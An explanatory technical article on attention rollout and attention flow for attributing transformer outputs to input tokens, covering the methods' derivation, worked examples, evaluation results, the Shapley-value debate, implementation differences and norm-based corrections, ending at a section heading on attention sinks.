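# Attention rollout: tracing input tokens through transformer layers, and where the method fails

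## Why attention in a deep layer does not point to input tokens

Attention rollout is a method for estimating how much each input token contributes to the vectors in a transformer's deeper layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed it as a tool for visualizing and debugging models. A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in vision models, patches of an image), holds one vector for each position in the sequence, and rewrites these vectors in every layer. Much of the rewriting uses attention weights, numbers that set how much each position takes in from every other position. The weights are easy to plot as a heatmap, and many researchers have used such heatmaps to judge which words influenced the model. In the first layer, the weights do at least apply to the vectors of individual tokens, but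 in a deep layer they apply to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed across positions.

### One transformer layer, step by step

Let x_j be the vector at position j as it enters a layer. At the bottom of the network, x_j encodes the token at j and its place in the sequence. Three learned linear maps turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. For a receiving position i and a source position j, the layer takes the dot product of i's query with j's key and divides it by √d_k, where d_k is the length of the key vector; this scaling comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total for the row:

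A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d_k) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d_k)

Each row of A therefore sums to 1. Saying that position i "attends to" position j means only that A_ij is large. In encoder models such as BERT, each position can attend to the whole sequence. Decoder models such as GPT apply a causal mask, which restricts each position to itself and earlier positions.

The attention weights multiply the value vectors, and an output projection maps the result back to the width of x. The map from x to the value vectors and the output projection are both linear, so one can combine them into a single function f and write the attention output at position i as Σ_j A_ij f(x_j), where f(x_j) is the transformed value vector of position j. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own maps and its own matrix A, and the layer sums their outputs. BERT-base, which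 many experiments on this subject use, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and each head's value vectors contain 64 numbers.

Next comes the residual connection: the layer adds its input to the output of attention, so that the new vector at position i is

x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij f_h(x_j)

with h running over the heads. The old vector thus passes upward alongside whatever the heads bring in from elsewhere. Layer normalization subtracts from a vector the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Its place varies between models. The original transformer and BERT normalize after the residual addition ("post-LN"). GPT-2 and many later models normalize the input to attention instead and leave the running sum alone ("pre-LN").

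The last part of the layer is a feed-forward network, two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) gives the full post-LN sequence. The network maps a normalized vector c_i to W_2 max(0, W_1 c_i + b_1) + b_2, and the layer then adds c_i back and normalizes a second time. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes this network as operating "separately and identically on each position", so information moves between positions only through attention. That is the main reason for hoping that attention weights alone might be enough to trace that information.

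### How positions and tokens come apart

After one layer, the vector at each position is a blend of its own token and whatever that position attended to. The second layer computes its queries, keys and values from these blends, and each later layer mixes them further. A weight A_ij in layer 6 is how much position i draws from the vector at position j in that layer, and the token that entered the network at j may contribute only a small part of that vector.

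Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder, with eight heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers, to predict whether the missing verb of a sentence should be singular or plural. A classifier predicted the answer from the final vector of an added position, CLS, with 96% accuracy. For the input "the key to the cabinets", the correct answer depends on "key". In the top layers, however, the CLS row of the attention matrix is almost flat, as if all the words mattered about equally. In layer 1, the position that stands in for the verb attends mostly to "key", and in layer 3, CLS attends mostly to that stand-in position. Information about "key" can thus reach CLS through the stand-in, but someone who looked at layer 3 alone would conclude that the model had based its decision on a placeholder.

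How far does the mixing go in a large pretrained model? Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured it in BERT-base on 408 examples with an average length of 58 tokens. They computed the gradient of each hidden vector e_i with respect to each input embedding x_j, and turned the lengths of these gradients into shares:

c_ij = ‖∂e_i/∂x_j‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_i/∂x_k‖

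A position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% of the measured sensitivity after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. An even split over 58 tokens would give each one 1.7%, so the token was still strongly over-represented at its own position after the last layer. But by then nearly nine tenths of the sensitivity was to other tokens, mostly near neighbours, although the share for distant tokens grew in the later layers. In the first three layers, a position's own token was always the largest contributor. By layer 6, another token contributed more at 18% of positions, and in the last two layers this rose to 30%.

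In the same experiments, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the hidden vectors back to the input embeddings and looked up the nearest token in the same sentence. This recovered the right token 93% of the time even from the last layer. Without the trained map, the hidden vectors stayed close to their own input embeddings only up to about layer 4. The high recovery rate is compatible with a token contributing only a small part of the vector, because a small but distinctive trace can be enough to pick it out of the few dozen tokens in its sentence. Attribution depends on the size of that contribution, and a high attention weight on position j does not establish that much of what flows from j came from token j.

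Abnar and Zuidema therefore distinguish "embedding attention", the raw weights over the vectors of the layer below, from "token attention", which would be weights over the input tokens themselves. Rollout is an attempt to estimate token attention from embedding attention. It multiplies together the attention matrices of every layer up to some depth, with an allowance for the residual connection, to estimate how much of the vector at position i came from input token j. The calculation does not use the model's prediction. Even an accurate estimate would describe only where the vector's contents came from, and using it to explain why the model chose one output over another requires a further assumption.

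### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

When rollout appeared, researchers were already arguing over whether attention explains anything. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested text classifiers with a single attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. On movie-review sentences, the attention weights had a mean rank correlation of only about 0.4 with gradient-based importance, and for many inputs they could construct very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, zeroed out attention weights from the highest down until the model's decision flipped. In 10 of their 16 models with an encoder, removing weights in order of gradient flipped the decision with fewer deletions than removing them in order of attention on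 more than half of the test cases. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and altered them separately for every input, which makes alternatives far too easy to find. They also held that an explanation need not be the only possible one. They succeeded in training whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention, but on three of four datasets the resulting weights were poor guides for a simpler word-by-word classifier (an F1 score of 0.700 on IMDb film reviews, against 0.905 with the original weights). They concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which matches what drove the output, and that the alternative weights should worry anybody who wants a faithful one.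 They considered it largely unanswered whether a high weight on a word leads the model to its prediction. The question was even more open for transformers because, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) observes, the debate mostly concerned classifiers with one attention mechanism.

Jain and Wallace also tested a model with no recurrent encoder, in which attention falls on individual word embeddings, each passed separately through a small projection. The correlation between attention weights and gradients on the same sentences rose to 0.69. The weights track importance fairly well when the vectors under attention still correspond to single words, but much of the agreement disappears once an encoder has blended the words, as each layer of a transformer also does.

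Brunner and colleagues proved that the argument about alternative weights also applies to transformers. The output of one head is the product AT, where A is the matrix of attention weights and the rows of T are the transformed value vectors. With n tokens, T has n rows, but its rank cannot exceed the head's value dimension d_v. So if n is larger than d_v + 1, A can change without changing AT, even with every weight kept non-negative and every row sum kept at 1. For a 128-token input to BERT, where d_v = 64, each row of A can shift slightly in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the model. This problem is separate from mixing and is already present in layer 1.

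### The measures for testing an attribution

Researchers cannot look up a token's true contribution, so they check attributions against how the model behaves when its input changes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, stress that every attribution score is relative to a reference, whether or not that reference is stated. It therefore helps to know what each measure compares the input with.

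Blank-out, as Abnar and Zuidema use it, replaces one token at a time with UNK, the vocabulary entry for unknown words, and records how much the predicted probability of the correct class changes. Gradient saliency keeps the original input and differentiates the output with respect to a token's embedding. The score is usually the length of the resulting vector, which measures how sensitive the output is to a very small change in that embedding. With both methods, a larger value marks a more important token. Their rankings can be compared with rollout's, but they don't establish whether rollout is correct.

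The comparison itself is usually a Spearman rank correlation. One converts both lists of scores to ranks and correlates the ranks. If there are no ties, this comes to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_j d_j² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_j is the difference between the two ranks of token j. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no consistent relation and −1 the reverse order. Higher is better, in the sense of closer agreement with whichever ranking serves as the reference. As a point of comparison, Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

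The results for raw attention fit the mixing argument well, though not perfectly. Abnar and Zuidema correlated the CLS row of each layer with blank-out on 2,000 test sentences from the verb task. The mean correlation was 0.69 in layer 1, where the weights fall on actual tokens. It dropped to 0.10 in layer 2 and to about −0.1 in layers 3 and 4, then partly recovered to 0.20 and 0.29 in the last two layers. The correlation with gradients recovered more strongly at the top, to 0.46, compared with 0.53 in layer 1. Individual sentences varied widely around all these means.

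Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test a whole group of top-ranked tokens at once. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define them as follows. Let p(·) be the probability of the class that the model predicted from the full input x, and let r be the tokens that the attribution ranks highest:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

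sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If r contains what the model relied on, removing it should lower the predicted probability a lot, and keeping only r should lower it little. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are therefore better. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues average the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. They measure changes from the model's prediction on the complete input and report a random ordering of the tokens as a baseline. On their movie reviews, the random ordering scored 0.058 for comprehensiveness and 0.330 for sufficiency, while attention weights scored 0.129 and 0.097. Some publications reverse the sign, so the direction needs checking in each one. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), for example, higher sufficiency is better.

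Deletion and insertion curves are the counterpart for images. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) remove pixels in order of claimed importance, plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed, and measure the area under the curve. A good attribution makes the probability fall sharply early on, so a lower deletion area is better. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, and a higher area is better. Deleted pixels are set to a constant value, while insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) offers a way to interpret these areas. A deletion area of 0.27 for a picture of an albatross means roughly that 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer recognizes the bird at all. In a text model, the same early drop would produce a large comprehensiveness score.

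## How rollout multiplies attention matrices across layers

Rollout starts from a simplified formula for a single layer. Let V be the matrix whose n rows are the vectors at the n positions as they enter a layer, and A the layer's n by n attention matrix. Abnar and Zuidema describe the attention step as

V′ = V + AV = (I + A)V

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is a large simplification of the exact expression, x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij f_h(x_j). The two agree if every transformed value vector f_h(x_j) is just x_j divided by the number of heads. The sum over heads then becomes an average attention weight, and all that the layer does is mix the vectors it receives. Layer normalization and the feed-forward network do not appear in the formula at all.

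Each row of I + A sums to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve the matrix:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

The rows of Â sum to 1, so one can read Â_ij as the share of position i's new vector that comes from position j. Halving does not change the ranking of tokens, because a product of L halved matrices is (1/2)^L times the product of the unhalved ones, and every entry shrinks by the same factor. The formula's important assumption is that the old vector and the attention output have equal weight, which later measurements on trained models do not support.

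To get from one layer to several, one lets the shares compound. Suppose CLS takes 30% of its layer 2 vector from some position k, and position k took 40% of its layer 1 vector from the token "key". Then 12% of the CLS vector came from "key" by this route. With the layers numbered from the bottom, the rollout up to layer l is

R_1 = Â_1, R_l = Â_l R_(l−1)

and for the whole network R_L = Â_L Â_(L−1) ⋯ Â_1. Row i of R_L estimates how the vector at position i divides among the input tokens. Written out, one entry is

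R_L(i, j) = Σ Â_L(i, k_(L−1)) Â_(L−1)(k_(L−1), k_(L−2)) ⋯ Â_1(k_1, j)

where the sum runs over every choice of intermediate positions k_1 to k_(L−1). Each choice is one path from position i at the top down to token j at the bottom, and the weight of the path is the product of the weights on its edges. With 58 tokens and 12 layers there are about 2.5 × 10^19 such paths for each pair of end points. Matrix multiplication adds them up without listing them. Since the rows of every Â sum to 1, so do the rows of the product, and one can plot a row of R_L just like a row of ordinary attention.

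Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity as O(d n²) for d layers and n tokens. This fits the calculation of a single output row, which multiplies the CLS row of the top matrix by each lower matrix in turn, working downward, with n² multiplications per layer. The recursion above instead carries the complete matrix upward, which takes n³ multiplications per layer with ordinary matrix multiplication, or O(d n³) in total. For 12 layers and 512 tokens, the single-row calculation takes roughly 3 million multiplications and the full recursion takes roughly 1.6 billion, but the full recursion returns the rollout for every position at every depth.

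### A three-token example

Take a network with two layers and an input of three tokens, CLS, "key" and "cabinets". The layer 1 attention weights, before and after the mixture with the identity matrix, are:

| Receiving position | Attention to (CLS, key, cabinets) | Row of Â_1 |
|---|---|---|
| CLS | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
| key | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) |
| cabinets | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0.4, 0.6) |

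In layer 2 only the CLS row is of interest. Its attention weights are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), which favour "cabinets" over "key" by three to one. Mixed with the identity they become (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The rollout for CLS multiplies each of these by the matching row of Â_1 and adds the results:

- CLS: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.37
- key: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.32
- cabinets: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.31

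Rollout therefore scores "key" slightly above "cabinets". CLS attends heavily to the "cabinets" position in layer 2, but that position attended heavily to "key" in layer 1, so rollout assigns that part of the weight to "key".

It is worth seeing how much of this result comes from the identity matrix. Multiplying out the two mixtures gives

R_2 = ¼ (I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2 A_1)

The first term covers the path that follows the residual connection in both layers. The next two cover paths with one attention step, and the last covers paths with two. For CLS, the four rows are (1, 0, 0), (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.08, 0.68, 0.24), and their average is the rollout. Multiplying the raw attention matrices without the residual connection would give only the last row, where "key" has nearly three times the weight of "cabinets". Raw layer 2 attention gives more weight to "cabinets". Rollout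 gives the two tokens nearly equal weight because it weights all four terms equally. A different residual weight would change their relative weights.

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed a second method, attention flow, in the same paper. It uses the same graph and mixed weights but treats each weight as a capacity. A flow assigns each edge an amount no greater than its capacity, and inflow must equal outflow at every intermediate node. An input token's score is the largest possible total flow between it and the chosen top position. A standard maximum-flow algorithm computes this score separately for each token.

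In the three-token example, flow between the top CLS position and "key" can take three routes. The route through CLS in layer 1 is limited to 0.2, the smaller of 0.6 and 0.2. The routes through the key and cabinets positions are limited to 0.1 and 0.3, so the total is 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.6 for "cabinets" and 0.7 for CLS, so attention flow returns (0.7, 0.6, 0.6) and no longer distinguishes the two nouns. With more layers, different paths share edges, so their bottlenecks cannot simply be added as they are here.

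The attention flow scores sum to 1.9 because each token's score is computed separately, with the network's full capacity available each time. Each score is therefore an upper limit and can never be lower than the token's rollout score. The amounts that rollout sends along the paths to a token always fit within the capacities, so they form one of the possible flows, and the algorithm picks the largest. Depth also affects the two methods differently. A path that stays at one position through every layer has a capacity of at least 0.5 on every edge, so that position's own token keeps a flow score of at least 0.5 however many layers there are. In rollout, the weight of that path shrinks with each multiplication.

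Attention flow takes far more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema give its complexity as O(d² n⁴), so doubling the input length multiplies the bound by 16, compared with 4 for a single row of rollout. Metzger, Siber and colleagues extended the method to models with decoders in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022). They reported running times of 1.4 to 2.1 seconds on a personal machine for GPT-2 with a prompt of about seven words. For larger inputs, they suggest merging neighbouring layers or grouping tokens before running the algorithm, which loses some accuracy.

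### The original experiments

The main test used the six-layer verb-number model, which has no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods would need a correction before use on a decoder. They compared rollout and flow with blank-out and gradients on the same 2,000 sentences as raw attention. The mean correlations by layer were:

| Reference and method | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
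| Blank-out: raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Blank-out: rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Blank-out: flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients: raw attention | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Gradients: rollout | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Gradients: flow | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

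In the final layer, rollout and flow agree with blank-out far better than raw attention does (0.71 and 0.70 against 0.29). The gain is smaller when gradients are the reference (0.54 and 0.61 against 0.46), and flow does better than rollout in that comparison. Flow also gets close to its final value by layer 3 or 4, while rollout climbs more slowly. Abnar and Zuidema conclude that flow is more reliable than rollout.

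The table also allows a comparison less favorable to rollout, which the paper does not make. Raw attention in layer 1 reaches 0.69 with blank-out and 0.53 with gradients, almost the same as rollout through all six layers. For this model and this task, the first layer's heatmap alone would have ranked the words about as well, on average. That fits the mixing argument, but it is weaker evidence that rollout recovers anything from the deeper layers.

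In layer 1, rollout differs from raw attention only by the added identity matrix, but the correlation with blank-out falls from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout. For the CLS row, adding the identity raises the score of CLS itself to at least 0.5 and halves all the others, so the order of the other tokens cannot change. The whole drop must come from CLS moving to the top of the ranking. One token can have such a large effect because the inputs are short. With seven tokens, moving the lowest-ranked one to the top reduces a perfect correlation to 0.25. In higher layers, the weight of CLS on itself declines as the residual path contributes less, which may explain some of rollout's steady rise from 0.32 to 0.71.

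Abnar and Zuidema also tested the methods on DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, after fine-tuning it on SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences with positive or negative labels. In the final layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They used only 100 sentences, and the results for single sentences had a spread of about 0.2, so the differences between the methods mean little. All three correlations are close to zero, as they acknowledge. Verb agreement may be an easier case because one or two words determine the answer.

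The remaining evidence comes from individual sentences. The verb-number model correctly classifies "the article on NNP large systems", and changing "article" to "articles" reverses its answer. Rollout and flow both give high weight to "article", but also to "systems", the noun that could mislead the model. The model gets "here the NNS differ in that the female" wrong, and both methods give high weight to "NNS" (a tag that stands for a plural noun), although it is not the subject of the missing verb. Changing it to a singular tag reverses the model's answer, so the high weight does point to the cause of this error. Rollout concentrates its weight on fewer tokens than flow, which Abnar and Zuidema found sensible for the second sentence but less so for the first.

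They also tested pronouns with a pretrained BERT. They masked the pronoun in a sentence, compared the model's probabilities for "his" and "her", and checked which person the masked position drew on more. In "The author talked to Sara about [mask] book", the model gave a higher probability to "his", and rollout and flow both put more weight on "author" than on "Sara". In "Mary convinced John of [mask] love", the model gave a higher probability to "her", but rollout put more weight on "John", and only flow put more on "Mary". Two sentences are weak evidence, and the test assumes that a model which predicts "her" must have drawn more on "Mary" than on "John", when it could have used "John" to rule out "his".

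Abnar and Zuidema explain the difference between rollout and flow by how strictly each uses the attention weights. Rollout passes information on in exactly the proportions given by the weights, whereas flow computes the maximum that could get through. Since the weights only crudely approximate what moves through the model, following them exactly need not give more accurate results, and by their account a looser method can do better.

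### Are the flow scores Shapley values?

The case for attention flow soon acquired a theoretical side. A Shapley value is a way to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Let v(S) be the payoff when only the players in S take part. Player i's Shapley value is its average contribution over all n! orders in which the players could join:

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ [v(players before i, together with i) − v(players before i)]

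The Shapley value is the only division of the payoff that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. For example, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and two players who always contribute equally get equal shares. For this reason, many researchers use Shapley values to explain predictions, with the input features as players.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flows are Shapley values when the players are tokens in a single layer. They run the maximum-flow algorithm once on the whole graph and define v(S) as the flow that passes through the tokens in S. Blocking a token then removes exactly the flow through it, regardless of the order in which tokens are blocked, so that flow is its Shapley value. They extended a proof about raw attention weights to argue that rollout scores cannot be Shapley values.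 In that proof, a missing token's attention goes to the remaining tokens, so the payoff depends on how many tokens are present and hardly at all on which ones.

Metzger and colleagues disputed the argument for flow. Suppose that two tokens each connect with capacity 0.5 to an intermediate position that can pass only 0.5 upward. Either token can supply the full amount alone, so whichever joins second adds nothing. One token's contribution therefore depends on whether the other is present, even though they are in the same layer and have no direct connection. The algorithm might also assign the whole 0.5 to one token and none to the other, which would violate the condition that equal players receive equal shares. To fix this, they run a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema did, and define the payoff of a set as the sum of its members' flows. The result is then a Shapley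 value, but they call this correspondence trivial.

The three-token example shows a related problem, which is that more than one flow can be maximal. If all three input tokens share one flow from the top CLS position, the largest possible total is 1, because the edges out of CLS have capacities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. But (0.7, 0.3, 0), (0.7, 0, 0.3), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and rollout's (0.37, 0.32, 0.31) all reach that total within the capacity limits, so the algorithm may return any of them. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) point out in *Generalized Attention Flow* that a maximum flow is often not unique, and since Shapley values are unique, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's scores cannot be Shapley values. When they built the same network in two equivalent ways, one with the edges reversed, the solver found different flows for every combination of sequence length and depth they tried.

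Azarkhalili and Libbrecht fix this by adding a penalty to the optimization problem. For an edge with flow f and capacity u, the penalty is

−μ [log f + log(u − f)]

where μ is a small positive number. It grows without limit as an edge approaches empty or full, so the solution stays away from both extremes. With the penalty there is exactly one best flow, and a small enough μ brings it as close to the maximum as one likes. They then prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values.

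Uniqueness is an improvement, since an attribution should not depend on the direction in which the solver reads the graph. The Shapley result adds much less, because the new proof, like the one from 2021, calculates the flow once and keeps it fixed, so the payoff of a set is simply the sum of its members' scores. Any list of scores, including rollout scores, would be Shapley values under a payoff defined this way. The contrast that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky drew depends on redistributing attention when a token is missing in one case and keeping the flow fixed in the other. A Shapley value would be informative about the model only if the payoff measured something about its prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky list as a limitation that their result holds only for total flow, which they think reflects the model's confidence but not whether it is correct.

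Azarkhalili and Libbrecht made a second change, to the capacities, and this one shows up in the measurements. Besides the average attention weights, they tried the gradients of the output with respect to those weights, and the product of the two, with negative values set to zero. None of the three versions adds an identity matrix for the residual connection. They measured a form of comprehensiveness on five text classification datasets, masking the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of tokens and averaging the results. Higher is better:

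| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow, attention only | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow, gradients only | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.366 |
| Flow, attention × gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

Flow from attention alone beats rollout on four of the five datasets, in line with the original preference for flow. The version that uses both gradients and attention has the best score of the 14 methods Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared on every dataset except Yelp, where two rival methods do better. They attribute the Yelp result to slang and typing errors in the reviews but do not test that explanation. On IMDB, switching the capacities from attention to gradients while keeping the same optimization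 method raises the score from 0.313 to 0.491, so much of the advantage comes from the gradients. When they masked the lowest-ranked tokens instead, the version with gradients and attention again did best on most datasets. However, the two scores for attention-only flow on Amazon in this second test match those from the first to the last digit, which suggests a copying error. The optimization also takes longer as inputs grow and does not generally run in parallel, although they report running times in practice comparable to those of other methods.

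### Heads, and what the code actually computes

All the results so far assume one attention matrix per layer, but a real layer has one for each head. Abnar and Zuidema average these matrices, which they say they do for simplicity. The average gives equal weight to a head that adds a large vector to the residual stream and one that adds almost nothing. It can also obscure one head's clear target when several others spread their attention widely.

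Metzger and colleagues found an example of this in RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, after fine-tuning it for sentiment. The model gave "John is a good killer." a probability of 0.89 for negative sentiment and less than 0.01 for positive. Adding a smiling emoji raised the positive probability to 0.59, but attention flow still marked "killer" as the most important word and gave the emoji little importance. When they calculated the flow for each head separately, some heads had a flow to the emoji of 1.0, the highest possible value.

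One might therefore want to follow each head separately through the network, but there is no good reason to connect head 3 in layer 5 with head 3 in layer 4. Since each layer sums the outputs of its heads, any head can use what any earlier head wrote. In an appendix, Abnar and Zuidema keep the heads separate only in the layer under study. For head k in layer l, the rollout is

R_l^k = A_l^k R_(l−1)

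where R_(l−1) treats each layer below as having a single head. This shows which input tokens a particular head draws on, given everything that all the heads beneath it have mixed. The appendix describes the lower layers as summing their heads, whereas the main text averages them. The difference matters if one adds the identity afterwards. Eight summed heads plus one identity matrix leave the residual connection with a ninth of the total weight instead of half. Metzger and colleagues did follow single heads through all the layers. They caution that a head's task in one layer may have nothing to do with its task in the next, but report that in practice heads seemed to keep their roles and that the results were often easy to interpret.

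More recent work on vision transformers also avoids the plain average. *There is More to Attention* (2025) keeps the heads separate throughout the rollout and filters each one by its own mean and standard deviation, arguing that averaging dilutes the strong heads. *GMAR* (2025) still averages the heads, but uses gradients to weight each one.

Some implementations of rollout change the method, and people who use a ready-made library may not know which variant they are running. Two changes are especially common. One replaces the average over heads with the largest or smallest weight that any head gives, and the other sets the smallest weights in each layer to zero before multiplying. Both appear to come from vit-explain, code for image models that Gildenblat published in 2020. *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images* (2024), which used this code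 with 80% of the weights discarded, credits it with both options and says that discarding weights is meant to make the picture crisper and more interpretable. Abnar and Zuidema's definition includes neither option, but PnPXAI's *AttentionRollout*, part of a library of explanation methods, cites their paper as its reference and by default uses the minimum over heads and discards 90% of the weights.

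These options can change how the tokens rank. In the three-token example, dropping every attention weight below 0.3, adding the identity and rescaling the rows to sum to 1 gives scores of 0.347 for CLS, 0.306 for "key" and 0.347 for "cabinets", so "cabinets" now ranks above "key". Discarding weights also strengthens the residual connection as a side effect. The usual code discards the smallest weights across the entire matrix, so a position that spreads its attention evenly may lose all of it. After rescaling, that position passes on only its own vector.

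Combining heads by maximum or minimum similarly changes how much information moves between positions. Suppose one head puts all of position 1's attention on position 1 and another puts all of it on position 2. After mixing with the identity matrix and rescaling, position 2 supplies 25% of the new vector with the average, 33% with the maximum and nothing with the minimum.

Implementation details also affect the scores. An attention visualizer for image models on Hugging Face follows vit-explain and discards 90% of the weights by default. It also rescales the matrix incorrectly, dividing each column by the sum of the row with the same number instead of dividing each row by its own sum. This mistake has no effect when the heads are averaged and nothing is discarded, because all the sums are 1, but it distorts the scores under the default setting. PnPXAI puts each new matrix on the right of the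 product, which is correct only if its loop starts from the last layer. PyHealth, a library for models of medical records, keeps to the original definition. It averages the heads, discards nothing, puts later layers on the left and ignores any request to explain a particular class. Two programs can therefore cite the same paper for "attention rollout" and still rank the tokens of one input differently, so a published comparison with rollout is hard to interpret unless it states how the heads were combined and whether any weights were dropped.

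## Correcting attention weights by the length of value vectors

Rollout treats an attention weight as the share that one position takes from another. But a head computes the sum Σ_j A_ij f(x_j) at position i, so the size of each term depends on the length of the transformed value vector f(x_j) as well as on the weight A_ij. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two tokens whose transformed value vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 4. The weighted vectors have lengths of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the second token's vector is twice as long even though its weight is a quarter of the first's.

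Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed replacing A_ij with the length, or norm, of the weighted vector, ‖A_ij f(x_j)‖. They call this norm-based analysis. This change would make little difference if all the vectors a head reads were about equally long, so they measured the lengths.

### Vector lengths in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 sequences from Wikipedia, each with two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. Within a head, the standard deviation of ‖f(x)‖ was on average 22% of its mean. It was 12% in the most uniform head. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The vectors x that enter a layer vary less in length (12% on average), and the map f stretches some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others. They therefore attribute most of the variation to f.

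For some tokens, larger attention weights tend to go with shorter vectors, so the 22% spread in length changes a heatmap more than it would if length and weight were unrelated. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for [SEP], the separator that BERT's input format places after each paragraph, −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. [SEP], CLS and punctuation are also the tokens that dominate BERT's attention heatmaps. Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that [SEP] receives very large weights, although changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. They guessed that a head attends to [SEP] when it has nothing to collect, which they called a "no-op" (no operation). Kobayashi and colleagues found that [SEP], CLS and punctuation generally contributed little once vector lengths were included, which supports that guess.

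The vectors also tend to be longer for rarer words. When Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from the most to the least common in BERT's training text, rank correlated with vector length at 0.75 and with attention weight at 0.06. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT thus reduces the influence of common words mostly by giving them shorter vectors, so a plot of the attention weights shows little of this effect.

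For a test with a known answer, they turned to translation. In a translation model, each decoder position attends to the words of the source sentence, and one can take the source word with the highest score as the translation of the current word. They trained German-to-English models with five random seeds and compared the resulting word pairs with reference alignments. One can match the source word either with the English word that the decoder has just received as input or with the one it is about to output, and they tried both. The alignment error rates, in percent, were as follows (lower is better):

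| Matched with | Layers | Attention weights | Weighted vector lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output word | Average | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Output word | Best | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Input word | Average | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Input word | Best | 29.8 | 25.0 |

The best result is close to those of two dedicated alignment programs, fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0). The gap in the best layer widened to 38.7 against 26.3 with eight heads per layer instead of four. Much of the improvement comes from the end-of-sentence token, which, like [SEP] in BERT, gets heavy weights but has short vectors.

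Finding the best layer normally requires the reference alignments. Choosing the layer with the largest average weighted length also gave 25.0 for input words, but it gave 83.0 for output words, and Kobayashi and colleagues do not explain the difference. The test measures agreement with a linguistic standard, so it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Attention sinks in language models

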